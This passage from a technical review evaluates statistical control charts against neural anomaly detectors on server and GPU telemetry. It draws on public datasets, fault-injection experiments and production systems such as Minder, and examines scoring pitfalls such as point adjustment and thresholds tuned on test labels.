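The researchers who published the dataset in 2019 tested their own detector, OmniAnomaly, on it. This neural network learns to reconstruct normal readings from windows of recent data and raises an alarm when a new reading is very improbable given its reconstruction. They reported an F1 score of 0.886, well above the scores of three other neural detectors.

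In *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026) retrained the network 100 times for each server because its results depend partly on chance. They compared it with a score based on principal components and with an even simpler score, the absolute value of the average of the 38 standardised metrics. They applied two threshold rules to each method. The first was an extreme-value threshold estimated from the reference period. The second was a grid search that tried thousands of thresholds on the test data and kept the one with the best F1 according to the labels.

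The table gives the average F1 over the 28 servers, with the standard deviation between servers in brackets. "Adjusted" refers to point adjustment, a scoring rule explained below.

| Method | Extreme-value threshold, adjusted | Grid search, adjusted | Extreme-value threshold, unadjusted | Grid search, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAnomaly | 0.746 (0.283) | 0.933 (0.082) | 0.188 | 0.312 |
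| Principal components | 0.594 (0.343) | 0.930 (0.096) | 0.245 | 0.485 |
| Plain average | 0.567 (0.335) | 0.886 (0.138) | 0.217 | 0.414 |

In the adjusted grid search, the network and the principal components score within 0.003 of each other. Changing the threshold rule matters much more, shifting the principal-component score by 0.34. The plain average scores only slightly lower even though it ignores correlation, so many of the faults must be large enough for almost any method to detect.

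The averages don't show how much results differed between servers. With the extreme-value threshold and adjustment, OmniAnomaly scored above 0.80 on three servers where principal components scored close to zero, and the pattern was reversed on a fourth. Alves and colleagues could match the original 0.886 only by picking the best runs for each server.

Their principal-component score is not T². It keeps just enough components to explain half of the variance and calculates

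score = ‖z − v₁‖/e₁ + … + ‖z − vₖ‖/eₖ

where z is the standardised reading, vⱼ is the eigenvector of component j, with length 1, and eⱼ is that component's share of the variance. T² measures how far a reading lies along each component. This score measures the distance from the reading to the tip of each eigenvector, which for a large deviation is nearly the same as the plain distance from the mean.

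The difference matters a great deal in the earlier example of a GPU whose utilisation and throughput have a correlation of 0.9. The score is 2.5 for the faulty reading, (+1.5, −1.5), and 3.3 for a quiet server with both metrics 1.5 standard deviations below average, so it ranks a harmless lull as more abnormal than the fault. T² is 45 for the fault and 2.4 for the lull. The comparison therefore shows that a crude distance can keep up with a neural network on this dataset, but it doesn't test a real T² chart or the residual statistic Q.

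The scaling of the data also favored the network. OmniAnomaly's preprocessing uses the minimum and maximum of each metric over the whole test half, which an operator could not know in advance. The principal-component method used only statistics from the reference period.

The number of false alarms may be more informative to an operator than any of these F1 scores. The extreme-value threshold was set to target one false alarm per 10,000 readings, or two to three per server over the test half. OmniAnomaly produced about 100 separate false alarms per server, nearly six a day. One server produced a large share of them, but even without it the average was about three per server per day, or about 3,000 a day across a thousand servers.

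### Credit for a whole fault

Point adjustment counts every reading in a labelled fault as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. This is sensible in that an engineer who has received an alarm doesn't need another one every minute until the fault ends, but it can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

Suppose a recording of 1,000 minutes contains one fault that lasts 100 minutes:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
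|---|---|---|
| Faulty minutes flagged | 60 | 1 |
| Healthy minutes flagged | 20 | 5 |
| First alarm during the fault | Minute 3 | Minute 95 |
| F1, unadjusted | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| F1, adjusted | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Adjustment credits both detectors with all 100 faulty minutes, so their scores now depend only on false alarms, and B scores higher even though its alarm came when the fault was almost over. A detector that flags 1% of minutes at random would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one minute of this fault, and would then typically score about 0.96.

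Long faults make the problem worse. On one server in the dataset, a single fault lasting about two days accounts for 3,161 of the 3,708 faulty minutes. A detector that flags any one minute of that fault gets an adjusted recall of at least 85%.

OmniAnomaly flagged only about 21% of the readings in a fault on average, so it gains a lot from the adjustment. Without it, principal components overtake OmniAnomaly under both threshold rules. But when Alves and colleagues pooled the readings from all servers before calculating F1, OmniAnomaly scored slightly higher with the extreme-value threshold, at 0.238 against 0.220.

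Rankings can also depend on how detectors divide a recording into windows. In *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026) reject point adjustment as biased and compare separate windows with overlapping ones. On single-metric data, averaging the errors from overlapping windows improved detection by up to 28% on average and changed the ranking of the methods. Simple reconstruction methods, including one based on principal components, remained competitive.

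### Control charts under the same conditions

Control charts have mostly done badly in the few comparisons that include them. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (2022) tested 16 methods, including a multivariate CUSUM and a MEWMA, on the Server Machine Dataset and four others. They tried 1,000 thresholds for each method and used the best. Even so, the CUSUM came last on the server data among the conventional methods, a group that also included autoregression and principal components. The Server Machine Dataset was the only one of the five on which the F1 scores of conventional, machine-learning and neural methods differed significantly, and the neural networks had the highest average there.

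This is the closest test of a textbook multivariate chart on server telemetry, and the result counts against the CUSUM as a baseline. But the CUSUM was probably not well prepared, since Audibert and colleagues describe no correction for autocorrelation or time of day. The charts did better on other datasets. The MEWMA had the best F1 of the conventional methods on data from a water-distribution testbed, and the CUSUM ranked anomalies best of those methods on a NASA dataset.

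The server data also lack contextual anomalies, the faults for which T² has the clearest advantage. In these, each metric looks normal by itself and only the context is wrong. Audibert and colleagues list only single-point and collective anomalies in the dataset. The water testbed has contextual faults, including a valve that opened before the tank had drained to the usual level. Neural networks found three faults in the testbed that all the conventional methods missed.

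CUSUM did even worse on software performance tests, which measure how quickly successive versions of a program run. For *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues had eleven Mozilla engineers mark the changes in 174 series of these measurements. Each series has a single metric, so the charts are not multivariate.

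| Method | F1, default settings | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's existing method, based on a t-test | 0.706 | n/a |
| Moving-average chart (EWMA) | 0.407 | 0.408 |
| Shewhart chart | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Page-Hinkley, a form of CUSUM | 0.291 | 0.387 |
| CUSUM | 0.220 | 0.313 |
| No alarms at all | 0.407 | n/a |
| An alarm every 300 readings | 0.263 | n/a |

With default settings, CUSUM scored below a rule that raises an alarm every 300 readings regardless of the data. Even after the researchers had tried 750 combinations of settings, it scored below a method that never raises an alarm. (Silence earns 0.407 because the scoring counts the first reading of every series as a change that everyone has found.)

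Much of this may be due to the scoring. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within five readings of a change that an engineer had marked. The textbook CUSUM described earlier takes about ten readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so a typical alarm for such a shift would count as false and the change as missed. Mozilla's method compares the readings before a software revision with 12 readings from that revision onwards. It takes at least as long to reach a decision, but the scoring doesn't penalise the wait because the method dates the change to the revision itself. The comparison would have been fairer if each change the CUSUM detected had been dated from the last time its sum was zero.

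Locating the change does matter to Mozilla, because engineers need to know which revision to fix. When they began deploying a combination of methods, they reduced the margin from five readings to one, because five covered a full day of measurements. An engineer watching for a failing GPU would care much more about when the alarm arrived than about locating the change.

In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods on data from GraalVM, MongoDB and SAP HANA. Nearly all of the methods need the complete series before they can analyse it. The average F1 was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 when the labels were used to choose the best settings for each series. Tuning raised one method's precision from 3% to 86%. They treat the tuned figures as an upper limit, since nobody has the labels in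 advance. They did not test CUSUM, but they cite two earlier studies in which it reliably found small performance changes with few false alarms.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Results are much less favorable in a benchmark that keeps the test labels out of the tuning. Islam and Miranskyy (2026) tested four neural networks on four public collections in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*. They trained on the first 70% of each recording, chose the thresholds within that period, and tested once on the rest.

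The comparison included only one simple method, Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and treats readings that are easily separated from the others as unusual. It included no T² or CUSUM chart, but the last step of every detector was close to a one-variable control chart. This step compared the average error over the latest few readings with the mean and standard deviation of a longer moving window.

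The scoring rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that raises no alarms scores zero. Of the 29 groups of data, 23 had anomalies in the test period. In six of those 23, no detector scored above zero.

The worst failures occurred on Exathlon, a set of recordings of data-processing jobs with injected faults and about 2,300 metrics. For one application, the neural networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292, while Isolation Forest scored 47. In a recording from that application, the metrics had drifted away from their training average even when no fault was present, so normal readings kept triggering alarms. The same drift could cause false alarms on a T² chart with a fixed reference period.

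Isolation Forest did not consistently perform best. On Microsoft's cloud metrics, which are single series, the best neural network beat it in every group where any detector succeeded. On server-error metrics from IBM's cloud, no detector scored above zero. The full IBM recording has about 117,000 metrics but only 39,365 readings, so T² could not run unless the number of metrics was reduced first.

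### Outages that the labels left out

A high score can mean little if the labels omit the difficult failures, even when the threshold is set honestly. For *Lessons Learned from Anomaly Detection in Chameleon Cloud*, Qasim, Hankendi and colleagues collected resource metrics for 65 management services at the Chicago site of Chameleon Cloud, a testbed for computing research. The data covered 14 listed outages and the month before each one. The team tested OmniAnomaly and three other neural detectors, but no simple baseline.

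The detectors flagged a reading if its reconstruction error exceeded the 99th percentile of the training errors, and flagged a service if enough of its readings during the outage were abnormal. With three days of training data and a cut-off of 10% of readings, a detector called TranAD reached an F1 of 0.957. Thirty days of data raised this only to 0.970 and increased the training time from 14 minutes to 125. Models trained on a month of data from half a year earlier did much worse, often flagging every service, because normal resource use had changed.

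The labels make the high scores hard to interpret. Ten of the 14 outages have no service labelled as anomalous, in most cases because the trouble was at another site. In two others, a network repair and a software upgrade, every service is labelled anomalous. If all 65 services appear in each event, those two events account for 130 of the 135 positive labels. A T² chart would probably have detected the upgrade too, because the upgrade shifted the metrics significantly. Qasim and colleagues also assigned the labels after running the detectors, by checking whether the flagged services had unusual metrics. A fault that all four detectors missed was therefore less likely to receive a label.

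Three of the outages were failed tests of basic functions. For example, users could not reserve a machine because no public addresses were free, or could not upload a file. Resource metrics hardly changed, and the researchers labelled every service as normal. They acknowledge that their method misses such failures, but a detector that raised an alarm during one would get a lower F1 score. TranAD's F1 of 0.957 therefore measures how well it detected changes in resource use, and is a much weaker guide to how many outages it would catch.

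Expert labels can also be inconsistent or incomplete. Five people marked each performance series that Costa and colleagues used. Together they marked 5,815 distinct changes, but all five agreed on only 618. At Mozilla, the existing alert system missed about 42% of the changes in the engineers' own annotations. Yet engineers had manually added missed alerts to only 6.8% of alert groups over a year, which on its own would suggest that the system missed little.

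### What a fair test needs

Recorded data make it possible to test every detector on exactly the same faults, which is impossible in live operation. But they are weak evidence about AI systems in particular. The Server Machine Dataset has no GPU metrics. Chameleon's users can run AI workloads, but the operators collect no resource metrics from the machines those users rent. The software performance data come from browsers, databases and a Java virtual machine. In one of the few comparisons on AI hardware, Minder's developers tested their detector for faulty machines in model training against Mahalanobis distance.

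A fair test of T² or CUSUM as a baseline would give every detector the same data, including any workload information, and would not use the test period to scale it. The chart also needs corrections for autocorrelation and the daily cycle. It makes sense to include a plain average and a detector that never raises an alarm, since both have beaten more sophisticated methods.

Researchers should then set all thresholds before looking at the test labels, aiming for the same false-alarm rate across methods. A reasonable target is one false alarm per server per week, or about one in 10,000 one-minute readings. The reference half of the Server Machine Dataset has only about 25,000 readings per server, too few to check such a low rate on each machine, so researchers would have to pool the servers. They should also report the false-alarm rate in the test period, because drift can make it far higher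 than intended.

Finally, each fault should count once, however long it lasts, with the delay measured from its start to the first alarm. In the point-adjustment example, detector A would have a delay of 3 minutes and B a delay of 95. A also had more false alarms, so the researchers would have to raise its threshold until its false-alarm rate matched B's before declaring it the better detector.

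## Fault-injection experiments on AI workloads

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers cause a fault on purpose, for example by capping a GPU's power, and check whether they can detect it in the telemetry. They know when the fault began and what caused it, information that is often uncertain in the labels on recorded data. They can also test GPU servers, which are mostly missing from the public recordings. But they choose the faults and their severity, and a detector will look good if its developers inject the faults they designed it to find.

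Du and colleagues' test of LatencyPrism, which charts a single latency residual, is the experiment closest to a textbook control chart. In other experiments, a statistic like T² is usually one part of a larger system, so its contribution takes some work to identify.

### Unveil's three detectors

*Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2026) describes Unveil, a system that looks for fail-slow faults, which slow a machine-learning job without crashing it, producing an error or changing the model's answers. A cloud operator usually can't look inside a customer's virtual machine, so Unveil uses only metrics that the host machine can measure. The researchers began with over 700 metrics, grouped the highly correlated ones, and kept about 400 per host.

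Unveil samples the metrics every 100 milliseconds and cuts the data into three-second windows, with a new window starting every second. For each metric in a window it calculates statistics such as the mean, variance and autocorrelation, and joins them all into one long vector. Three detectors then compare the vector with all earlier windows, starting from the first five:

- The z-score detector averages the absolute z-scores of all the statistics, ignoring correlation.
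- The Mahalanobis detector reduces the vector to principal components that keep 95% of the variance, and measures the distance from the mean of the earlier windows.
- The third detector is an isolation forest, the simple method from Islam and Miranskyy's benchmark.

The first two flag a window if its score is above the 99th percentile, and the forest is configured for an anomaly rate of about 1%. Unveil treats a window as anomalous if at least two of the three flag it.

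The Mahalanobis detector is close to a principal-component T² chart, but it charts statistics of windows instead of single readings, its reference period keeps growing, and it has no residual statistic Q. In the earlier example of a busy GPU generating few tokens, the fault appeared only in Q. The detector is also unreliable at the start, when it has only five overlapping windows covering seven seconds. Five vectors can vary in at most four directions, so it starts with at most four components for hundreds of metrics.

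### The injected faults and their fingerprints

After flagging a window, Unveil tries to identify the fault. It ranks the statistics by z-score and works down the list until it has three kinds of metric, such as GPU power or network throughput. The names of these metrics and their abnormal statistics form the window's fingerprint. If at least two of the three match a known fault's fingerprint, Unveil can run a repair script.

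Chen and colleagues built the library of signatures by injecting four faults on a small cluster of V100 GPUs:

| Injected fault | What the researchers did | Loss of throughput | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory misplacement | Ran the communication process on the processor far from the network card | 40% over TCP, 5% over InfiniBand | Not reported |
| Misplaced network interrupts | Handled network traffic on the far processor | 32% | 53.6 s |
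| Memory fragmentation | Forced the system to use 4-kilobyte memory pages instead of 2-megabyte ones | 39% | 164.0 s |
| GPU power throttling | Gradually lowered the power limit | Depended on the workload | 34.8 s |

These delays are hard to judge without the average run length on a healthy machine. A detector that checks one window a second and flags 1% of healthy windows raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The vote should make false alarms less frequent, and overlapping windows make them cluster, but a delay of 164 seconds could still be partly due to chance. A match with the right signature is better evidence than the delay that the detector responded to the fault.

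The signatures are odd. One for memory misplacement combines periodic changes in GPU memory clocks, a change in the PCIe link and a trend in processor frequency, although the GPU is healthy. An engineer who looks at the metrics with the largest deviations may therefore suspect the wrong component, as can happen after a T² alarm. With hundreds of metrics and many statistics for each, some signatures may also be chance patterns from the test cluster. Unveil did recognise all four faults on a second cluster, with L40S GPUs, which is reassuring, but it mistook one window of the fragmentation test for power throttling.

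### What the detector table measures

An injected fault slows a job only while the job uses the affected resource, so Chen and colleagues had no independent record of which windows were really abnormal. They used the fingerprints as a substitute, calculating one for every window whether or not a detector had flagged it. They defined these measures:

- Signature hit rate is the share of flagged windows in a faulty run whose fingerprint matches the injected fault.
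- Signature coverage is the share of windows matching the injected fault that the detector flags.
- Healthy contamination is the share of flagged windows in a healthy run whose fingerprint matches any known fault.

| Detector | Signature hit rate | Signature coverage | Healthy contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 6.2% | 81.3% | 3.2% |
| Isolation forest | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 23.4% | 15.6% | 0% |
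| Z-score and isolation forest both flag | 46.4% | 39.5% | 0% |
| All three flag | 21.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| At least two of three flag | 40.0% | 51.2% | 0% |

Healthy contamination counts only the false alarms that resemble a known fault, so it can be 0% even when there are other false alarms. If the vote flagged 50 windows in a healthy run and none resembled a known fault, all 50 would be false alarms, but contamination would still be 0%. A low figure is also expected because the researchers had discarded any fingerprint that appeared in their healthy baseline run on the V100 cluster. An operator who ran the Mahalanobis detector without the signature library would have to deal with every false alarm.

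For every 100 windows that match the injected fault, the vote flags about 51, plus about 77 other windows. Mahalanobis distance flags about 16 plus about 51 others, and the z-score flags about 81 plus more than 1,200 others. Some of these other windows may reflect real effects of the fault with a different fingerprint, but the table can't show how many.

Mahalanobis distance contributes more to the vote than its poor results on its own suggest. Requiring the z-score to agree with it leaves its hit rate and coverage unchanged, so the z-score apparently flags nearly every window that Mahalanobis distance flags. The isolation forest mostly flags different windows. The vote therefore amounts to the windows that the z-score and forest both flag, plus those that Mahalanobis distance flags, which raise coverage from 39.5% to 51.2%.

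The measures also favour the z-score. A fingerprint consists of the statistics with the largest z-scores, so a window is more likely to match a signature if individual statistics are extreme. T² has its advantage when only the combination of metrics is unusual, but the largest z-scores may then be mostly noise, and a correct detection might not be counted. The table is therefore weak evidence against T², though it also gives little support for using T² alone.

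### Slow language models

Chen and colleagues also tested the full system on two language models on the L40S cluster. They first capped the GPUs' power at 100 watts while the cluster served Llama-3.1-70B, one request at a time. Throughput fell by 7% to 31.4 tokens per second, but the 95th percentile of time to first token rose to 2.3 times its normal value. A power cap slows prefill more than decode because prefill needs more arithmetic. Unveil detected the fault within 33.6 seconds, matched its signature and ran the repair script.

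With the much larger Qwen3-235B, reducing the use of large memory pages raised the 95th percentile of time to first token by a factor of 1.7. Throughput and time per output token did not change, so a chart of throughput alone would not have shown the slowdown. Unveil detected it about 31 seconds after it began.

Memory misplacement and misplaced interrupts had no measurable effect on either model's speed, and Unveil found no windows that matched either fault's signature. Chen and colleagues consider this desirable because an operator doesn't need an alarm about a harmless fault. That is reasonable for the current workload, but the next customer's job might depend more heavily on the network. The test also doesn't show whether Unveil correctly ignored the faults or was unable to detect them.

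The power cap may have been easy to detect because GPU power is one of Unveil's metrics. A three-sigma chart of power alone might have detected it as quickly, but the published comparison does not include one.

Without power readings the same kind of fault can be very hard to find. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, injected 120 faults into a language-model service on a cluster of eight machines with one A100 GPU each. They gave 24 methods the time of each fault and asked them to rank six software components by how likely each was to be the source. One of the simplest methods, NSigma, measures how many standard deviations each metric has moved from its earlier mean. The table shows how often three of the methods ranked the faulty component first:

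| Injected fault | NSigma | CIRCA, a causal method | MM-BARO, which also uses logs and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor overload | 100% | 40% | 13% |
| Memory leak | 70% | 80% | 77% |
| Network delay | 93% | 70% | 33% |
| GPU power throttling | 17% | 20% | 10% |

NSigma is close to a set of Shewhart charts, and it clearly beat more complex methods on processor and network faults. But these faults were large. The network fault delayed all incoming traffic by one second, and the memory leak often crashed the affected process. NSigma's task was also easier than a control chart's because it did not have to detect that a fault had begun.

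NSigma's 17% for GPU throttling matches random guessing. Scheinert and colleagues halved the GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts, which slowed token generation but left GPU utilisation and memory use unchanged. The inputs they list include GPU utilisation but not power. Replacing NSigma with T² would not have helped with GPU readings that did not change. LatencyPrism's chart responded to faults such as locked GPU clocks because it measured the time of each decode step directly.

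### A separate ellipse for each kind of work

eACGM comes closer to T² than Unveil does in one respect, because its alarm is a limit on Mahalanobis distance. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *eACGM*, model healthy operation as a mixture of several normal distributions, each with its own mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ. This suits a server that has several legitimate operating modes. The system assigns each new reading x to the distribution under which it is most probable, and raises an alarm if its density p there is below a threshold δ. For d metrics,

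−2 log p(x) = (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ) + log|Σₖ| + d log 2π

The first term on the right is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the last is a constant. With one distribution, the alarm rule is the same as a T² chart's. With several, each operating mode has its own ellipse, and the distance limit is smaller for modes that vary more because their log|Σₖ| is larger.

Xu and colleagues tested the method while training GPT-2, a small language model, on two machines with 12 A40 GPUs in total. They created GPU contention by making several processes share a GPU, and communication faults by delaying and dropping network packets. They also ran the competing detectors themselves:

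| Injected fault | Mixture, accuracy | Mixture, F1 | Isolation forest, accuracy | Random forest, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU contention | 65.1% | 0.587 | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Network delay and packet loss | 85.0% | 0.808 | 70.5% | 75.0% |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look because the dataset had about five normal samples for every abnormal one, and at that ratio a detector that never raises an alarm is right 83% of the time. That baseline is only approximate, since the F1 for GPU contention seems too high for a five-to-one ratio, and the ratio may have differed between faults. Communication faults were probably easier to detect because the system measured the latency of messages between GPUs, which is almost exactly what the researchers had altered. For GPU contention, it had to rely on resource metrics such as utilisation, memory and temperature.

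The random forest surprisingly did worse than the mixture, even though it learns from labelled faults and the mixture does not. The researchers may not have tuned the forest well. They also didn't test a single normal distribution, so their results can't show whether a mixture is better than ordinary T².

### Rival detectors in other hands

Chen and colleagues ran eACGM themselves and got much worse results. From the host, it missed all four of their faults. Its scores for healthy and faulty runs were indistinguishable in the memory-misplacement test, even though the fault lengthened a fine-tuning job by 10.5%. It did detect the faults when run inside the virtual machine, where it could trace the model's software.

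Xu and colleagues designed eACGM to combine resource metrics with traces of GPU programs, Python calls and messages between GPUs, most of which a host cannot observe. Its failure here is therefore stronger evidence that the missing inputs matter than that Gaussian mixtures work poorly. The comparison is fair for a cloud operator who has only the host's data, but giving the mixture the same 400 metrics as Unveil would have tested the statistical method better.

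Chen and colleagues also tested Prodigy, a reconstruction-based neural network like OmniAnomaly. Aksar, Sencan and colleagues developed it for scientific computing in *Prodigy* (2023), using 156 processor and memory metrics and no GPU metrics. In their own tests on two supercomputers, it achieved F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.88, but they chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data. They left out exponential smoothing, the technique behind the moving-average chart, because they regarded it as a forecasting method that would struggle with complex patterns.

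In Chen and colleagues' memory-misplacement test, Prodigy flagged many faulty readings, but also more than half of the healthy ones. It also missed the reduced-GPU-power cases, which is unsurprising because it had no GPU metrics. The researchers had trained it on only one healthy run, and Aksar and colleagues had already found that Prodigy needs more. Its F1 was 0.58 with four healthy samples, all from one job on four machines, and 0.90 with 16 samples. The test shows that Prodigy is a poor choice when healthy data are scarce, but not how it would perform with a proper reference period.

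### Small clusters and faults present from the start

Unveil's largest test cluster had 16 GPUs, and Chen and colleagues did not test it in a production cloud. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with about 1,500 failures injected across dozens of training jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs. But that experiment tested a tool that traces communication between GPUs to find GPUs that join an operation late, so it provides no evidence about control charts on resource metrics.

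The choice of faults also limits what Unveil's results can show. The researchers changed the hardware between building the signature library and testing it, but they injected the same four faults with the same small test programs. They imitated memory fragmentation by changing a system setting, whereas real fragmentation develops gradually in long-running jobs. A gradual change would be harder to detect with a reference period that keeps growing.

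Even when a fault is sudden, Unveil's alarm may stop while the fault continues. If the 99th percentile comes from all earlier windows, as the description suggests, the faulty windows gradually raise the limit. After an hour of healthy operation, about 36 seconds of a fault is enough to fill 1% of the history. The 99th percentile can then be the score of a faulty window, and fewer and fewer new windows will exceed it. Unveil can still repair a fault that it recognises in the first half-minute, but an alarm that stops later doesn't show that the system has recovered.

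Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Unveil can miss a fault that appears in the first five windows and then remains stable. It can still detect a misconfiguration that has no effect until the job begins to use the affected resource. But if a job uses the network heavily from its first second and its communication process runs on the wrong processor throughout, the job would look normal.

This gap is significant because faults of this kind are part of the reason for building Unveil. Operators often install and configure a batch of machines together, so one mistake can affect all of them before any job has run. Chen and colleagues therefore argue against detectors that need healthy machines or healthy past runs for comparison. Their own detector instead compares a job with its own past, but that past contains the same mistake. They suggest running benchmarks before deployment to find such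 faults.

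## Detectors used on production systems

In a large training job, hundreds of machines do nearly the same work at the same time, so a detector can compare each machine with the others instead of with its own past. A change in the workload affects all the machines alike, so one whose readings differ from the rest is probably faulty. This comparison can also reveal a fault that a machine has had since the job began.

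### Minder

*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that ByteDance had run on its distributed training jobs for over a year. On average, these jobs had about two faults a day, and engineers took more than half an hour to find the faulty machine by hand.

One fault shows why the search took so long. In a job on 128 machines, the PCIe link inside one machine slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second. That machine's network card could not empty its buffer, so it sent a surge of pause requests, which signal other devices to stop sending data. Network throughput then fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second on all the machines, and their GPUs had less work. A throughput chart on any machine could have detected the slowdown, but only the pause requests indicated which machine was the source, and the engineers took 40 minutes to find it.

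Minder checks each job at set intervals, for example every eight minutes. It fetches the last 15 minutes of per-second readings from every machine and goes through these steps:

1. It aligns the timestamps, fills gaps with the nearest reading and rescales each metric to a common range.
2. It selects the metric that best revealed earlier faults. Pause requests, processor use and a few GPU metrics rank highest.
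3. A small neural network, trained on that metric alone, compresses and reconstructs short windows of about eight readings, which removes much of the noise.
4. For each machine, Minder adds up the distances between its denoised window and every other machine's, and converts the sums into z-scores across the machines. The machine with the highest z-score becomes a suspect if the score exceeds a threshold.
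5. If the same machine remains the suspect for about four minutes, Minder raises an alarm. Otherwise it repeats the process with the next metric.

After an alarm, the cluster software replaces the machine and restarts the job from a recent checkpoint.

The fourth step resembles a Shewhart chart whose mean and standard deviation are calculated across machines instead of over a reference period. It works on one metric at a time, so it is not a T² chart. In a job with n machines, a single outlier can't have a z-score above √(n − 1), because it inflates the standard deviation. The smallest jobs in the study had four machines, where the maximum is about 1.7 and a three-sigma limit would never raise an alarm.

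Deng and colleagues report an average reaction time of 3.6 seconds, but this is only the time one check takes to run. Checks run every eight minutes, and the alarm is raised at the first check after a fault has lasted four minutes, so it comes between 4 and 12 minutes after the fault begins. Most abnormal patterns lasted more than five minutes before the job halted, so some alarms probably came after the halt, though even these would save time compared with a manual search.

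### The comparison with Mahalanobis distance

The researchers collected 150 faults over nine months. They trained the neural networks on data from the first three months and tested on the rest:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.788 | 0.767 | 0.777 |

The Mahalanobis method summarised each machine's readings by their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, reduced these features to principal components, and measured the distances between pairs of machines. The remaining steps were the same as Minder's. A textbook T² chart would compare each new reading with readings from a reference period on the same machine, so the result is only weak evidence of how such a chart would have performed.

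The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure either, because only Minder had the denoising networks. When Deng and colleagues removed the networks and measured plain distances between the raw readings, Minder's recall fell too. Part of the gap in the table may therefore come from noise that a moving average would have reduced. If the Mahalanobis method used the same windows of about eight readings, its estimates of skewness and kurtosis would have been mostly noise.

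The scoring is also lenient toward both methods. An alarm that names the wrong machine during a real fault counts as a missed fault, not a false alarm, so it doesn't lower precision. If all of Minder's misses were such alarms, only 81% of its alarms would have named the right machine. The test included only faults that engineers could later trace to a single machine.

### One alarm or several

Deng and colleagues looked through seven months of faults and recorded how often each metric showed an abnormal pattern. The table has the most common kinds of fault:

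| Fault | Share of all faults | Processor use | GPU metrics | Pause requests | Network throughput | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or lost data in memory (ECC error) | 38.9% | 80% | 66% | 9% | 46% | 57% |
| CUDA execution error | 14.6% | 62% | 57% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| GPU execution error | 7.7% | 50% | 71% | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Slow PCIe link | 6.6% | 0% | 8% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
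| Machine unreachable | 6.0% | 47% | 63% | 0% | 54% | 16% |
| Network card missing | 5.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Processor use is surprisingly informative about GPU faults. A fault often stops the processes on the affected machine, while the other machines keep theirs running as they wait for it. Processor use changed in about two-thirds of the faults that the researchers could classify, weighted by how common each type of fault is. It never changed when a PCIe link slowed, whereas pause requests always did.

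Deng and colleagues tried two joint versions of Minder. One combined the denoised readings of all metrics before measuring distances, and the other used a single neural network for all metrics. Both had lower recall than separate models for each metric. The researchers attribute this to giving every metric equal weight, which lets unaffected metrics obscure the one that reveals the fault.

T² has a similar weakness when a fault is confined to one metric that is only weakly correlated with the others. A slow PCIe link could be such a fault if this is true of pause requests. But neither joint version of Minder corrected for correlation as T² does, so the experiment can't show how much recall a T² chart would have lost.

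Separate alarms can also lower precision, since each extra metric is another opportunity for a false alarm. When the researchers added GPU temperature, clock speed and other GPU metrics, recall rose but precision fell. A reasonable compromise is to chart a few informative metrics separately and add a T² chart to detect unusual combinations of values. The separate charts would also show the engineer which metric had changed.

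ByteDance has also used much simpler rules. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a later system that starts a diagnosis when it finds invalid numbers, a fivefold jump in the training loss, or ten minutes without direct network traffic between machines. If a GPU is unavailable, the system removes the machine without further tests. A covariance matrix would add little to the detection of such obvious failures.

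### When the machines are not equivalent

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) gives three conditions for peer comparison. The fault must make the affected part behave differently from its peers, the faulty parts must be a minority, and the peers must be doing equivalent work.

Even in a very large training job, a GPU may have few exact peers, because the software splits the model across many GPUs and only those holding the same part do the same work. Wang lists a published run on 3,072 GPUs with only six equivalent copies, while a run of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 128. In a group of six, the largest possible z-score for one outlier is 2.2. Wang's own system avoids this problem by using a majority vote, and it compares progress, timing and numerical results directly instead of resource metrics.

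Minder compares whole machines at one-second intervals, over which their loads mostly even out, but averaging over a second can also hide a fault. In a test with four machines, Deng and colleagues slowed the PCIe links of two network cards and took readings every few milliseconds. The healthy cards sent their data in a burst and then waited, while the slow ones sent at a low, steady rate, so their totals over a full second could be nearly the same. Minder found both slow cards in the millisecond data, but ByteDance considers such frequent monitoring too expensive for general use.

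Minder also has trouble when many machines fail together. A switch restart can disconnect 32 of about 600 machines, and the disruption spreads to the others too quickly for per-second readings to show where it began. Such events make up less than 1% of faults, and a separate system monitors the switches.

Peer comparison is harder for a service that answers users' requests, and Deng and colleagues leave that application to future work. Du and colleagues note that training has fixed batches, a steady request rate and dedicated hardware, while in serving, requests vary unpredictably and several workloads may share a machine. Two healthy servers running the same model can have very different readings because one is summarising long documents. An operator could first predict each server's latency from its workload, as LatencyPrism does, and then compare the prediction errors between servers.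 The four-minute rule would also have to change, because a stall that ruins a chatbot's response may last only a few seconds.

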